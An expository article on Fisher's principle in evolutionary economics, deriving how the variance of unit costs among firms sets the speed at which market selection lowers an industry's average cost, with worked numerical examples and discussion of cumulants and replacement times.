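# Fisher's principle in evolutionary economics: how differences between firms set the speed of market selection

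## Selection among firms and the origin of Fisher's principle

In evolutionary economics, Fisher's principle is the proposition that competition changes an industry's average faster the more its firms differ from one another. Suppose some firms make a product cheaply and others make it expensively, and the cheap ones grow at the expense of the rest. The industry's average cost then falls, and the principle ties the speed of that fall to the spread of costs among the firms. In the simplest model the tie is a strict proportion: average unit cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of unit costs. J. Stanley Metcalfe, an economist at the University of Manchester, gave the principle its name and its economic form in the 1990s. He started from a theorem that Ronald A. Fisher, the British statistician and biologist, had published in 1930 about how fast natural selection raises fitness.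 (Biologists use the name "Fisher's principle" for something else, Fisher's argument about why so many species produce roughly as many males as females.)

### An industry as a population

Economists often describe an industry through a single representative firm. The idea goes back to the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall, who compared an industry to a virgin forest in which individual trees grow and decay while the forest as a whole stays much the same, so that one typical tree can stand for all of them. Andersen extends the comparison in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*. If the trees differ in productivity and the productive ones grow faster, the forest changes, and a typical tree is a poor guide to how it changes because it averages away the differences that drive the change.

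The alternative is called population thinking. In *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change*, Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006) define a population as a set of members that differ from one another, together with a selection process that acts on all of them. Firms belong to the same industry because the same market pressures sort them, however much they differ in other ways. Metcalfe and Ramlogan therefore describe uniform populations as "devoid of evolutionary potential". If every firm had the same costs and grew at the same rate, competition could not change the industry's average cost.

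The differences between firms also have to last for selection to work. Evolutionary economists assume that firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and investing, and change them slowly. Andersen attributes this to bounded rationality: managers have limited information and ability to calculate, so they do not all adopt the best available method as soon as it appears. If they did, differences in cost would disappear at once and selection would have nothing to act on.

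An industry's average can therefore move in two ways. Firms may change what they do, by inventing, imitating, learning or drifting, all of which Andersen groups under innovation. Or firms may stay the same while the better ones grow relative to the worse. This is selection, the only process Fisher's principle covers. Metcalfe and Ramlogan also account separately for firms that enter or leave.

### Why firms count by market share

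In a hypothetical industry with two firms, one makes its product at £10 a unit and sells 900 units a year, while the other makes the same product at £6 and sells 100. The industry's average cost per unit sold is £9.60. Some years later, each firm sells 500 units a year. Neither has changed its methods or its unit cost, but the industry's average has fallen to £8.

The simple average of the two firms' unit costs, £10 and £6, is £8 at both the start and the end, because it gives a firm with a tenth of the market the same weight as a firm with nine tenths. Only an average that weights each firm by its market share changes when market shares change. If s is a firm's share of output and h is its unit cost, this share-weighted mean is the sum of s times h over all the firms.

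The spread of costs should also be weighted by market share. The share-weighted variance is the average of firms' squared distances from the share-weighted mean, with each firm weighted by its market share. In the opening position it is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6², or 1.44. If the lower-cost firm instead sold only one unit in every thousand, the unweighted variance of the two costs would still be 4, but the share-weighted variance would be only about 0.016. The share-weighted variance is more useful because it accounts for firm size. If the lower-cost firm doubled its output in a year while its rival's output stayed the same, average cost would fall by about 33 pence if the firm had started with a tenth of the market, but by less than half a penny if it had started with a thousandth. The cost gap and growth rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the firm's initial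 size.

Cost per unit and hours of labour per unit should be weighted by each firm's share of output, but output per hour should be weighted by its share of employment. Suppose the figures for the two firms above were 10 and 6 hours of labour per unit instead of pounds. The output-weighted average is 9.6 hours per unit. The firm that needs 6 hours employs only 6.25% of the industry's hours, and weighting output per hour by employment shares gives 1/9.6 of a unit per hour, which agrees. Weighting output per hour by output shares gives the wrong answer.

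Metcalfe and Ramlogan looked at how much this matters in practice, using data on 459 American industries, rather than firms, from 1958 to 1997. They left out computers and semiconductors because they did not trust the price indices. They compared the weighted averages with simple ones that give every industry an equal share. For labour needed per unit of output, the pattern of output shares made the economy more efficient than the simple average implied, by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on the year. For output per worker, the pattern of employment made almost no difference until 1978, and after that it lowered the weighted average relative to the simple one. The economy's structure therefore seems to have helped on one measure and hurt on the other, so a claim that selection raised or lowered an industry's average means little unless it specifies the weights.

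### Fitness and the replicator equation

Biologists use the word fitness for reproductive success. Firms do not reproduce, but they do expand or contract, and evolutionary economists define a firm's fitness as the growth rate of its output. Fitness in this sense is distinct from both efficiency and profit.

At a price of £12, the low-cost firm earns £6 on every unit and the high-cost firm earns £2. Suppose the owners of the low-cost firm take all their profit out of the business and keep output at 100 units, while the owners of the high-cost firm reinvest all of theirs and grow by 5% a year. The high-cost firm is then fitter because it grows faster, although it is less efficient and earns less per unit. The industry's average cost rises from £9.60 to about £9.62 after a year.

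Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) argue in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* that when profit and investment are imperfectly correlated, the firm with the lowest unit cost is not necessarily the fittest. Owners differ in how much they want to expand, and growing firms may have to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises their costs. Holm and his co-authors defend models in which firms differ only in unit cost as a teaching device, but warn against treating them as descriptions of real markets. This warning applies directly to Fisher's principle, because a wide spread of unit costs changes the average only to the extent that low-cost firms grow faster.

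With fitness defined, the rule for market shares is short. If a firm grows faster than the industry as a whole, its share rises; if it grows more slowly, its share falls. The replicator equation puts this in symbols. Let s_i be the market share of firm i and g_i the growth rate of its output. Let ḡ be the average growth rate across the industry, with each firm weighted by its share, which is also the growth rate of the industry's total output. Then

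ds_i/dt = s_i (g_i − ḡ)

The left side is the rate at which the firm's share changes. The right side is its present share times the difference between its growth rate and the average. For example, a firm that grows by 10% a year loses share if its rivals average 12%. Andersen also calls this distance-from-mean dynamics.

Put numbers to it. The dear firm has 90% of the market and grows by 2% a year; the cheap firm has 10% and grows by 12%. The share-weighted average growth rate is 3%. The cheap firm's share rises at 0.1 × 9%, or 0.9 percentage points a year, and the dear firm's share falls at 0.9 × 1%, the same 0.9 points. Gains and losses always cancel, since shares must add up to one. (Over a whole year, as opposed to an instant, Metcalfe and Ramlogan's version divides the result by one plus the industry's growth rate, which gives 0.87 points here.)

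The equation is an accounting identity. It holds for any set of growing and shrinking quantities, whatever the cause, so no observation of an industry could refute it. It becomes a theory of competition only with an added claim about why growth rates differ, for instance that firms with lower unit costs grow faster. Fisher's principle needs both the identity and such a claim.

### From Fisher to Metcalfe

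Fisher published his result in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The theorem equates the speed at which an organism's fitness rises at a given moment with the genetic variance in its fitness at that moment. He was writing about genes, and the idea reached economics indirectly.

Fisher's ideas reached economics partly through statistics. In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian argued that economists need not assume businessmen calculate their way to maximum profit, which they cannot do under uncertainty. Some firms hit on good policies, by luck or otherwise, and competition keeps the firms that turn out to have made profits and removes the others. Alchian compared this to natural selection, but according to Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, he had learned Fisher's statistics at Stanford in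 1938, and his argument was statistical first and biological second. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy, Alchian replied that the theory stood without it. In Alchian's theory, selection depended on realised profit, not growth, and he did not specify how fast it worked.

Metcalfe and Ramlogan trace the idea that resources move between firms growing at different rates back at least to the British economist Jack Downie, writing in 1958. Foster (2000) names Downie and Josef Steindl (1952) as the neglected writers whose work Metcalfe built on, in *Competitive selection, self-organisation and Joseph A. Schumpeter*.

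Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter then founded the modern field with *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which modelled firms as carriers of routines and markets as selecting among them. Foster credits them with suggesting that Fisher's approach to natural selection could give economics a formal basis for treating evolution. Their book also shaped what economists meant by evolution. Andersen and Holm observe that, from 1982 onward, economic evolution implicitly meant a change in the mean of some characteristic across a population of firms, so evolution stopped when the mean stopped changing.

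Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, took up the suggestion. His main subject was increasing returns, where a firm's efficiency improves as it expands, and he needed a way to describe how a whole population of competing firms changes under selection. He states the principle in two forms. The one that later writers repeat is that when selection acts "in a constant environment" on "a population of diverse behaviours", the "rate of change of mean behaviour is a function of the degree of variety" across the population. The other form, which is more technical and more general, relates the rate of change of each moment of the distribution to higher moments. Moments are summary numbers, of which the mean is the first and the variance the second. The mean's rate of change depends on the variance, the variance's rate of change depends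 on the lopsidedness of the distribution, and so on.

The wording is cautious. "Mean behaviour" may be average unit cost or the average of any other trait that affects growth. "A function of" is weaker than "equal to" or "proportional to", and the exact relationship depends on the model of competition. The principle also requires a constant environment, a condition that Holm and colleagues think industries seldom meet.

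Four years later Metcalfe gave the principle its own chapter, "Fisher's Principle and the Process of Competition", in his book *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction* (1998). There he defended borrowing from Fisher against the suspicion that it treats firms as animals. He wrote that nothing in his argument was intrinsically biological analogy; "it is a matter of evolutionary logic". Fisher's statistics apply to any population whose members differ and grow at different rates, whether or not the population is biological.

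Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008), in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism*, quote this passage with approval and explain the distinction it rests on. An economist who models the business cycle as a pendulum is using an analogy, and every difference between an economy and a pendulum weakens it. The laws of motion, by contrast, apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite the differences between them. They treat selection as a general principle like the laws of motion.

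Metcalfe is surely right about the arithmetic, because the replicator equation needs only shares and growth rates. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that firms' costs stay steady for long enough or that growth follows cost, so economists have to study firms to check both. Foster accepts competitive selection as a general principle and calls Metcalfe's work an essential building block, but he denies that it is a complete theory of economic evolution, because it starts from existing variety and does not explain where new variety comes from. That objection is fair, but it does not undermine the principle as a claim about selection.

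The economic principle and the biological theorem are different claims, although Andersen makes them sound closer than they are by presenting Fisher's theorem as one application of a general Fisher principle. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, state the theorem as a claim about a partial change in mean fitness, meaning only part of the total change from one generation to the next. The theorem sets that part equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness (the portion of the variance that the average effects of single genes account for), divided by mean fitness when generations are discrete. Price (1972) was the first to make clear that the theorem covers only part of the change, after four decades in which most biologists had read Fisher as describing all of it.

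Metcalfe's principle does not involve genes or additive variance. It describes the total change that selection makes in the mean of a trait such as unit cost, and it assumes a constant environment, which Fisher's theorem, on Price's reading, does not require. Economists can derive the principle without the theorem, so a flaw in the theorem would not undermine the principle, and a proof of the theorem does not show that lower-cost firms take over their industries.

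## How differences in unit cost set the speed of selection

Deriving Fisher's principle from the replicator equation requires a reason why low-cost firms grow faster, and the usual reason is profit. Metcalfe, Ramlogan and Uyarra (2002) explain in *Economic Development and the Competitive Process* that firms with better methods earn more and so can invest more in new capacity, and that firms that add capacity faster than their rivals gain market share.

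### A model in which only costs differ

The simplest model of this chain lets firms differ in unit cost and in nothing else. Metcalfe traces the simplification from Marshall through Steindl, Downie and the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor to Nelson and Winter. Every firm makes the same product and sells it at the same price, p. Firm i has a unit cost h_i, which stays the same from year to year and at any scale of output. The firm therefore earns p − h_i on each unit, and its output grows in proportion to that margin:

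g_i = f (p − h_i)

Here f is the growth response, which is the same for every firm. If f is 0.05 and costs are in pounds, a firm whose unit cost is one pound lower than another's grows five percentage points faster per year. A firm whose cost equals the price stays the same size, and a firm whose cost exceeds the price shrinks.

A simple account of investment shows where a number like 0.05 could come from. Suppose a firm needs £10 of equipment for each unit it makes per year, and reinvests half its profit. With a margin of £4 per unit, it can invest £2 for every unit it makes. That buys enough equipment to make another fifth of a unit per year, so the firm grows by 20% a year. The growth factor f is the fraction of profit that firms reinvest divided by the capital they need per unit of yearly output, here 0.5/10 = 0.05. This assumes that firms do not borrow and can sell everything they make.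 The algebra below needs only the growth rule, not these assumptions about investment.

### The derivation

Begin with the industry's average growth rate. Writing Σ for a sum over all firms, and h̄ for the share-weighted mean cost,

ḡ = Σ s_i g_i = f p Σ s_i − f Σ s_i h_i = f (p − h̄)

The last step uses the fact that market shares add up to one. Now subtract this average from the growth rate of a single firm:

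g_i − ḡ = f (p − h_i) − f (p − h̄) = f (h̄ − h_i)

The price has gone. Putting the result into the replicator equation gives the change in each firm's share:

ds_i/dt = f s_i (h̄ − h_i)

A firm gains share when its cost is below the mean and loses share when its cost is above. Whether a cost of £10 helps or hurts a firm therefore depends on its rivals' costs, which fits the view of Metcalfe and colleagues that competitive advantage exists only relative to particular rivals.

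The mean cost is the sum of s_i h_i. Since no firm's own cost changes, the mean can change only because shares do:

dh̄/dt = Σ h_i (ds_i/dt) = Σ s_i (g_i − ḡ) h_i = Cov(g, h)

Cov(g, h) is the share-weighted average of each firm's deviation from the mean growth rate times its deviation from the mean cost. The sum above uses h_i instead of h_i − h̄, but the result is the same because the terms s_i (g_i − ḡ) add up to zero, so subtracting h̄ from every h_i doesn't change the sum. When low-cost firms grow faster than high-cost ones, the covariance is negative and mean cost falls.

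Everything so far in this step is accounting and would hold for any pattern of growth. The growth rule enters in the last line:

dh̄/dt = f Σ s_i (h̄ − h_i) h_i = −f Σ s_i (h_i − h̄)² = −f V

Again, subtracting h̄ from the final h_i doesn't change the sum. The two brackets then differ only in sign, so their product is minus the square of h_i − h̄. The share-weighted average of these squares is the variance, V. In this model, the function that Metcalfe left unspecified is simple proportionality, with f as the constant.

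### Three firms

Suppose an industry has three firms with unit costs of £8, £10 and £12 and market shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, and f is 0.05 per pound per year. The mean cost, weighted by market share, is £1.60 + £5.00 + £3.60 = £10.20.

| Unit cost | Market share | Distance from mean cost | Change in share, per year | Effect on mean cost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 20% | −£2.20 | +2.2 points | −4.84p |
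| £10 | 50% | −£0.20 | +0.5 points | −0.10p |
| £12 | 30% | +£1.80 | −2.7 points | −4.86p |

Each firm's change in share is f s_i (h̄ − h_i). For the £8 firm that is 0.05 × 0.2 × 2.2, or 0.022. The last column multiplies each change in share by the firm's distance from the mean, and its entries add up to 9.8 pence. The variance gives the same figure more quickly. V is 0.2 × 4.84 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 3.24, or 1.96, and 0.05 × 1.96 is 0.098. Mean cost is falling by just under ten pence a year, or about 1%. That is the rate at these shares, since the variance changes as the shares do.

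The £10 firm has half the market but contributes almost nothing to the fall in the industry's average cost, because its own cost is so close to the mean. The most expensive firm lowers the average about as much by shrinking as the cheapest does by growing. A long tail of high-cost firms can therefore make average cost fall as fast as a few very low-cost firms can.

### Why the price drops out

A higher price raises every firm's margin by the same amount. If f is the same for all firms, it also raises every firm's growth rate, and therefore the average, by the same amount, so the differences in growth between firms don't change.

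At a price of £12, the three firms grow by 20%, 10% and 0% a year, and the industry as a whole grows by 9%. At £10, they grow by 10%, 0% and −10%, and the industry shrinks by 1%. At both prices, the lowest-cost firm's growth is 11 percentage points above the industry average, the middle firm's is one point above it and the highest-cost firm's is nine points below it, so market shares change in the same way. The middle firm gains share even at £10, when it makes no profit and does not grow, because the industry is shrinking. In this model, the price sets the industry's growth rate but does not affect how output shifts between firms, which depends on their costs.

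Price does have a small effect on the fall in mean cost when growth is calculated year by year. Metcalfe and Ramlogan divide by one plus the industry's growth rate, and with this method mean cost falls by 9.0 pence in a year at a price of £12 and by 9.9 pence at £10. Price affects the result only because the method adds each firm's growth once a year. If growth compounds continuously, the price cancels out exactly.

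### Profit, growth and units

The price does matter for profit. If it stays at £12, the mean margin, p − h̄, rises as fast as mean cost falls, by 9.8 pence a year. With £10 of capital per unit, the three firms' rates of profit on capital are 40%, 20% and 0%, and their mean is 18%. The mean rate of profit rises at a speed equal to the fraction of profit reinvested times the variance of profit rates, which here is 0.5 × 0.0196, or just under one percentage point a year. If firms reinvested all their profit, the speed would equal the variance.

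For growth rates the constant is always one. As the mean growth rate is f (p − h̄), at a constant price it rises at f times f V, which is f² V. Since growth rates are costs multiplied by −f and shifted by a constant, f² V is also the variance of the growth rates:

dḡ/dt = Var(g)

In the example, the growth rates of 20%, 10% and 0% have a variance of 0.0049, so the industry's growth rate of 9% rises by about half a percentage point a year. The biologist Frank (1995) gets the equivalent result for fitness from the general covariance formula, which applies to any trait, by taking fitness itself as the trait. The slope of fitness on itself is one, so only the variance remains. Frank adds that people usually call this result Fisher's fundamental theorem. Unlike Fisher's own theorem, it concerns the whole change that selection makes in the mean. The result would not hold if the price fell along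 with costs.

Unlike the equation for growth, the equation for unit cost needs a constant to make its units match. Growth rates are measured per year, so their variance and the speed at which they change are both measured per year squared. Unit cost is measured in pounds, so its variance is in pounds squared, but the speed at which it falls is in pounds per year. Multiplying the variance by the growth response, which is measured per year per pound, gives pounds per year.

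It follows that the size of f depends on the unit of money. A value of 0.05 for costs in pounds is 0.0005 for costs in pence. Nor can one compare f directly between a £10 product and a £20,000 car, since a pound off the cost of a car is trivial. Dividing both sides of the formula by mean cost gets round this:

(dh̄/dt) / h̄ = −(f h̄) × (V / h̄²)

The term f h̄ is the growth a firm would gain from a cost advantage as large as the industry's mean cost. In the example, it is 0.51 a year. V / h̄² measures the spread of costs relative to their mean, and is 0.0188 here. Their product is 0.0096, the fall of about 1% a year found above, and it would be the same whether costs were measured in pence or dollars.

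### What the variance does to the speed

Because the formula squares each firm's distance from mean cost, doubling every cost difference makes mean cost fall four times as fast. Suppose the three firms had costs of £5.80, £9.80 and £13.80, twice as far from the same mean of £10.20. The gaps between growth rates double, so market shares move twice as fast, by +4.4, +1.0 and −5.4 points a year. Each point of share that moves also saves twice as much, because it moves between firms whose costs are twice as far apart. Mean cost therefore falls by 39.2 pence a year instead of 9.8. Doubling the growth response, f, would only double the speed. If every cost difference were halved, the speed would fall to a quarter, and f would have to be four times as large to make up for it.

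The speed of selection depends on the variance of unit costs, not on their level. If three firms all make the product for £5 and sell it at £12, each earns £7 a unit and grows by 35% a year, so selection leaves the industry's mean cost at £5 unless a firm changes its methods. Selection does lower the mean cost of the industry in the table, although that industry is far less efficient. A £1 tax on every unit would also leave the speed unchanged, because it would raise all three costs in the table, and their mean, by £1, and the variance would still be 1.96.

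Selection lowers average cost quickly only when firms with costs well away from the average still produce a good deal of the output. The speed of selection therefore does not measure how well an industry is performing.

### When firms do not sit on a straight line

In the model, every firm's growth lies exactly on a line that drops by f for each extra pound of cost. Real firms scatter around such a line, but the covariance form still holds. In *The signs of change in economic evolution*, Andersen and Holm (2014) write the covariance of a trait with fitness as the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fitting line through the firms, again weighted by size. They treat variance as the fuel of selection and the slope as its intensity. If either is zero, there is no selection effect.

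For the three firms the slope is −0.05, the negative of f. If they grew by 23%, 7.6% and 2% instead of 20%, 10% and 0%, no single growth response would fit. Growth would rise by 2.8 points for each pound of cost saved between £12 and £10, and by 7.7 points for each pound between £10 and £8. Yet the best-fitting slope would still be −0.05, and mean cost would still fall by 9.8 pence a year. The £10 firm would now lose share instead of gaining it, but the slope and the variance would still be enough to determine how fast mean cost falls.

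The slope may reflect other traits as well as cost. Holm and colleagues distinguish the total slope, which is used in the covariance, from the partial slope, which holds a firm's other traits constant. If low-cost firms also reinvest more, the total slope will be steeper than the effect of cost alone. The calculated change in mean unit cost is still correct, but the total slope would overestimate how much growth a firm could gain by cutting its costs.

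The same method works for averages that don't involve cost. Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan (2003), in *Adaptive Economic Growth*, apply it to the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squared shares, which is also the share-weighted average share, and it changes at twice the covariance between share and growth rate. The factor is two because a firm's share is both the weight and the trait. They use employment shares for American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1996 and find that the index fell and later rose, which would not have happened if all the industries had grown at the same rate. In the three-firm example, the index starts at 0.38 and at first falls by 0.0024 a year, because the firm with the lowest unit cost is also the smallest.

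### The assumptions

The result −f V holds when all firms have the same price and growth response, costs do not change, and no firms enter or exit.

A common price is most plausible where buyers can easily compare offers. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that firms have less room to charge different prices when market participants are better informed and connected. If prices differ, the speed becomes f times the covariance of price and cost, minus f V. For example, if each of the three firms charged £2 more than its own cost, all three would earn the same margin and grow by 10% a year, and selection would stop even though the variance of costs was still 1.96. Firms can charge more for a costlier product if it is also better, and Holm and colleagues stress that real firms differ in quality.

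In the derivation, f can come outside the sum because all firms are assumed to have the same growth response. Every firm must then turn a pound of margin into the same amount of growth, and shrink under losses at the same rate as it grows under profits. The assumption fails if some owners prefer to keep their firms small however profitable they are. Metcalfe (2010), in *Investment in the Theory of Evolutionary Competition*, drops it by letting firms differ in their propensity to invest as well as in unit cost.

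If firms' own costs change, the formula for the change in mean cost gains a second term, the share-weighted average of those changes. For example, if each of the three firms cut its unit cost by ten pence every year, mean cost would at first fall by 19.8 pence a year, ten from the firms' own savings and 9.8 from selection. The analysis needs more care when a firm's costs fall as it expands, because its growth then changes the cost differences that drive selection.

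A firm's exit can far outweigh these effects. In the model, a loss-making firm keeps shrinking but never quite disappears. If the £12 firm closed instead, and the others kept their outputs, mean cost would drop at once by 77 pence, from £10.20 to about £9.43. Selection at the starting speed would take nearly eight years to achieve the same drop. In Metcalfe and Ramlogan's accounting, the effect of entry is the newcomers' share of output multiplied by the gap between their mean cost and that of the continuing firms. A newcomer that took 5% of the market with a cost of £9 would lower the mean by 6 pence, and one with the same share and a cost of £13 would raise it by 14 pence.

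## How the speed of selection changes over time

The variance of unit costs gives the speed of selection only at one instant, because selection changes market shares, and with them the variance. In the three-firm industry, with costs of £8, £10 and £12, mean cost starts at £10.20 and at first falls by 9.8 pence a year. Thirty years at that speed would bring it to £7.26, less than any firm's cost. In the model, mean cost after thirty years is £8.23.

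### When the variance rises

Firms' own costs stay fixed in the simple model, so the variance can change only because shares do. Using the earlier rule for shares, ds_i/dt = f s_i (h̄ − h_i),

dV/dt = Σ (h_i − h̄)² (ds_i/dt) = −f Σ s_i (h_i − h̄)³ = −f M₃

The mean h̄ also changes, but this adds nothing because the share-weighted distances from the mean always sum to zero. M₃ is the third central moment, the share-weighted average of the cubed distances from the mean. Cubing preserves the sign of each distance, so M₃ is negative when a few firms lie far below the mean cost and the rest lie a little above it, and positive when a few lie far above it and the rest a little below.

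When the outlying firms have low costs, they grow and account for more of the industry's output, so the variance rises. When they have high costs, they shrink and the variance falls.

Selection can therefore speed up in one industry and slow down in another that starts with the same variance. Suppose that firms with a cost of £6 have 10% of the market in one industry and 90% in another, and that firms with a cost of £10 have the rest. Both industries have a variance of 1.44, and with f at 0.05 mean cost at first falls by 7.2 pence a year in each. Five years later it is falling by 14 pence a year in the first industry and by 3 pence in the second.

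The three-firm industry is a mild case of the first kind. Its M₃ is −0.384, so the variance, initially 1.96, at first rises by about 0.019 a year. It peaks at 1.98 after two years, when the lowest-cost and highest-cost firms have equal shares. It then falls to 1.70 after ten years, 0.98 after twenty and 0.07 after fifty. By year fifty, mean cost is falling by a third of a penny a year.

### The chain of cumulants

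M₃ also changes as shares move, at a rate that depends on another summary number. Metcalfe's more technical statement of the principle gives the general pattern, in which each moment's rate of change depends on higher moments. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) puts this pattern in an exact, simple form by using cumulants instead of moments.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance and the third is the third central moment. From the fourth onward, cumulants differ from central moments. The fourth cumulant is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, minus three times the square of the variance. It tends to be positive when a distribution has long tails on both sides and negative when it is flat and ends abruptly.

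Statisticians often treat cumulants as having no simple meaning, but Ahmed and colleagues find one in population growth. Applied to an industry, it goes as follows. Each firm grows at its own constant rate. Plot the logarithm of the industry's total output against time. The slope of the curve is the industry's growth rate, which is the mean of the firms' growth rates, the first cumulant. The curve gets steeper as fast-growing firms come to make up more of the total, and the rate at which it steepens is the variance. The rate at which the steepening itself changes is the third cumulant, and so on without end. Writing K_n for the nth cumulant of growth rates,

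dK_n/dt = K_(n+1)

For n = 1, this is the earlier result that the mean growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of growth rates. For unit costs, the relation has an extra factor of −f, so dK_n/dt = −f K_(n+1), and the formulas for the mean and the variance are the cases n = 1 and n = 2. Ahmed and colleagues trace the relation to a 1992 paper by T. F. Hansen, which they think biologists largely ignored.

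The chain holds only if growth rates are constant over time. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) shows that when they vary over time, the change in the mean has a second term besides the variance, which vanishes only in special cases. In the simple model of competition, a change in the market price breaks only the first link, because every cumulant after the mean depends only on the differences between firms' growth rates, which the price does not affect.

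Andersen and Holm simulate a population of 1,000 equal-sized members with a trait spread evenly around a mean of 0, with a variance of 1. Members with higher trait values grow faster. The starting distribution is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero and selection does not change the variance at first. But the distribution is also flat and has no tails, so its fourth cumulant is negative. This makes the third cumulant turn negative, which then makes the variance fall. After four rounds of selection, the mean has risen to 0.69, the variance has dropped to 0.68, and the skewness (the third cumulant scaled by the spread) has gone from 0 to −0.85.

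Selection among a fixed set of firms must eventually use up the variance in their growth rates, but it can increase that variance first. Ahmed and colleagues point out that selection raises the variance whenever the third cumulant of growth rates is positive, as it is at the start in the three-firm industry. Andersen and Holm's conclusion that selection in one direction "necessarily consumes variance" is therefore too strong.

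An industry's future speed of selection depends on the net change in its variance. LaGatta's theorem in *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) covers only what he calls the selective part of that change. So although he appears to claim that natural selection speeds up natural selection, his result gives no reason to expect competition to keep accelerating. In Andersen and Holm's simulation, members far from the old mean gained share over the four rounds, which by itself would have raised the variance by 0.16. But the mean moved by 0.69, and measuring distances from the new mean lowered the variance by 0.69², or 0.48. Overall, the variance fell by 0.32.

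### Looking ahead with the whole distribution

Forecasting the mean requires the variance, forecasting the variance requires the third cumulant, and so on. Neher and Shraiman (2011) note in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* that this sequence of equations never closes. Biologists call such a formula dynamically insufficient because it cannot by itself carry a model forward in time.

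The remedy is to start from all the firms and not from summary numbers. *On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) solves the general problem for a population whose whole initial distribution is known. For firms with fixed costs the solution takes one line. After t years the share of firm i is proportional to

s_i(0) × e^(−f h_i t)

and dividing by the total over all firms makes the shares add up to one. All the later figures for the three-firm industry come from this formula. An economist who has a list of firms' costs and shares, and trusts that f and the costs will hold, can compute the path of the average for as long as the firms survive. One who has only the industry's mean and variance can compute today's speed.

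### Why a normal distribution would improve for ever

In a normal distribution, the bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. If unit costs had exactly this distribution across an industry's output, selection would therefore never change their variance. Mean cost would fall at a constant speed, f V, and the whole curve would shift towards lower costs without changing shape.

Average cost cannot keep falling at a constant rate in a real industry. If unit costs followed a normal distribution with the same mean (£10.20) and variance (1.96) as the three firms, the mean would fall by 9.8 pence every year and pass zero after 104 years. By then the typical firm would make the product for nothing. The distribution contains such firms at the start, but they account for less than a trillionth of output. The mean falls steadily because groups of firms with ever lower costs, each rarer at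 the start than the last, take over in turn.

A finite industry eventually runs out of lower-cost firms. Among a thousand firms drawn at random from the bell curve, the lowest cost would typically be about £5.70, and the mean could not fall below that. Similarly, Neher and Shraiman point out that for organisms, the travelling bell curve requires an infinitely large population in which even the fittest imaginable type has at least one member. Otherwise, diversity disappears and adaptation stalls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows, in a model that proceeds generation by generation, that without mutation mean fitness rises until the population consists only of the fittest type (or types) present at the start.

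Smerlak and Youssef (2015) calculate this slowdown in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*. If there is a best possible value and the population is spread smoothly right up to it, the variance eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², because after a long time only types very close to the best still matter, and the width of that band shrinks as 1/t. Suppose unit costs start out evenly spread over a wide range, and f is 0.05. After 40 years mean cost is about 50 pence above the cheapest firm's, and it takes another 40 years to halve that gap to about 25 pence. Each further halving takes as long as all the time that has already passed.

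When there are only a few firms, the variance falls faster in the final stage. Once all but the two best firms have negligible market share, it shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between those two firms' growth rates. In the three-firm industry, the £8 firm grows ten percentage points a year faster than the £10 firm, so the variance eventually falls by nearly 10% a year.

Smerlak and Youssef also find the reverse case, in which selection raises the variance indefinitely because the upper tail of growth rates has no limit and is fatter than a normal curve's. Unit costs cannot go below zero, so this could describe an industry only for a time. In their simulation of a population with mutation, selection first used up the initial variety and left a distribution with a long tail of poor types. New mutations then allowed further gains, and the distribution moved back towards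 the normal shape. In an industry, new types would have to come from innovation and entry, since selection creates none.

### Two types of firm

The simplest industry with any variance has two types of firm, and here the whole path has an exact formula. Let q be the market share of the better type and D the growth gap, the difference between the two types' yearly growth rates. A gap of 2 percentage points means D = 0.02. The industry's average growth rate exceeds the worse type's by qD, so the better type grows faster than the average by (1 − q)D. The replicator equation then gives

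dq/dt = q (1 − q) D

The odds are the easier quantity to follow. They are the better type's share divided by the other's, q/(1 − q), which is also the ratio of the two types' outputs. The ratio of two quantities that grow at constant rates grows at the difference between the rates, so the odds are multiplied by e^D every year:

q/(1 − q) = (starting odds) × e^(Dt)

The same holds for any two firms in a larger industry, however many rivals they have.

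The variance of growth rates follows from the two distances from the average. The better type lies (1 − q)D above it and the worse type qD below, so

Var(g) = q(1 − q)² D² + (1 − q) q² D² = q(1 − q) D²

At a given gap this is largest when each type has half the market, where it equals D²/4.

Replacement takes as long as the odds take to grow from their starting value to their final one. A type with 1% of the market has odds of 1 to 99, and its odds reach 1 when it has half the market. This takes ln(99)/D years, or about 4.6/D, where D is the yearly gap in growth rates between the types. A gap of 2 percentage points gives about 230 years, and a gap of 20 points gives about 23.

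The table shows both cases from 1% to 99% for an industry where f is 0.05. At that value, a gap of 2 points corresponds to a cost difference of 40 pence per unit, and a gap of 20 points to a difference of £4.

| Share of the cheaper type | Years from 1%, 2-point gap | Years from 1%, 20-point gap | Yearly fall in mean cost, 2-point gap | Yearly fall in mean cost, 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
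| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.008p | 0.8p |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 0.07p | 7.2p |
| 50% | 230 | 23 | 0.2p | 20p |
| 90% | 340 | 34 | 0.07p | 7.2p |
| 99% | 460 | 46 | 0.008p | 0.8p |

### Square and proportion

The peak speed is proportional to the square of the gap, while replacement time is inversely proportional to the gap. A tenfold increase in the gap therefore raises the peak speed a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 20 pence a year, but makes replacement only ten times as quick.

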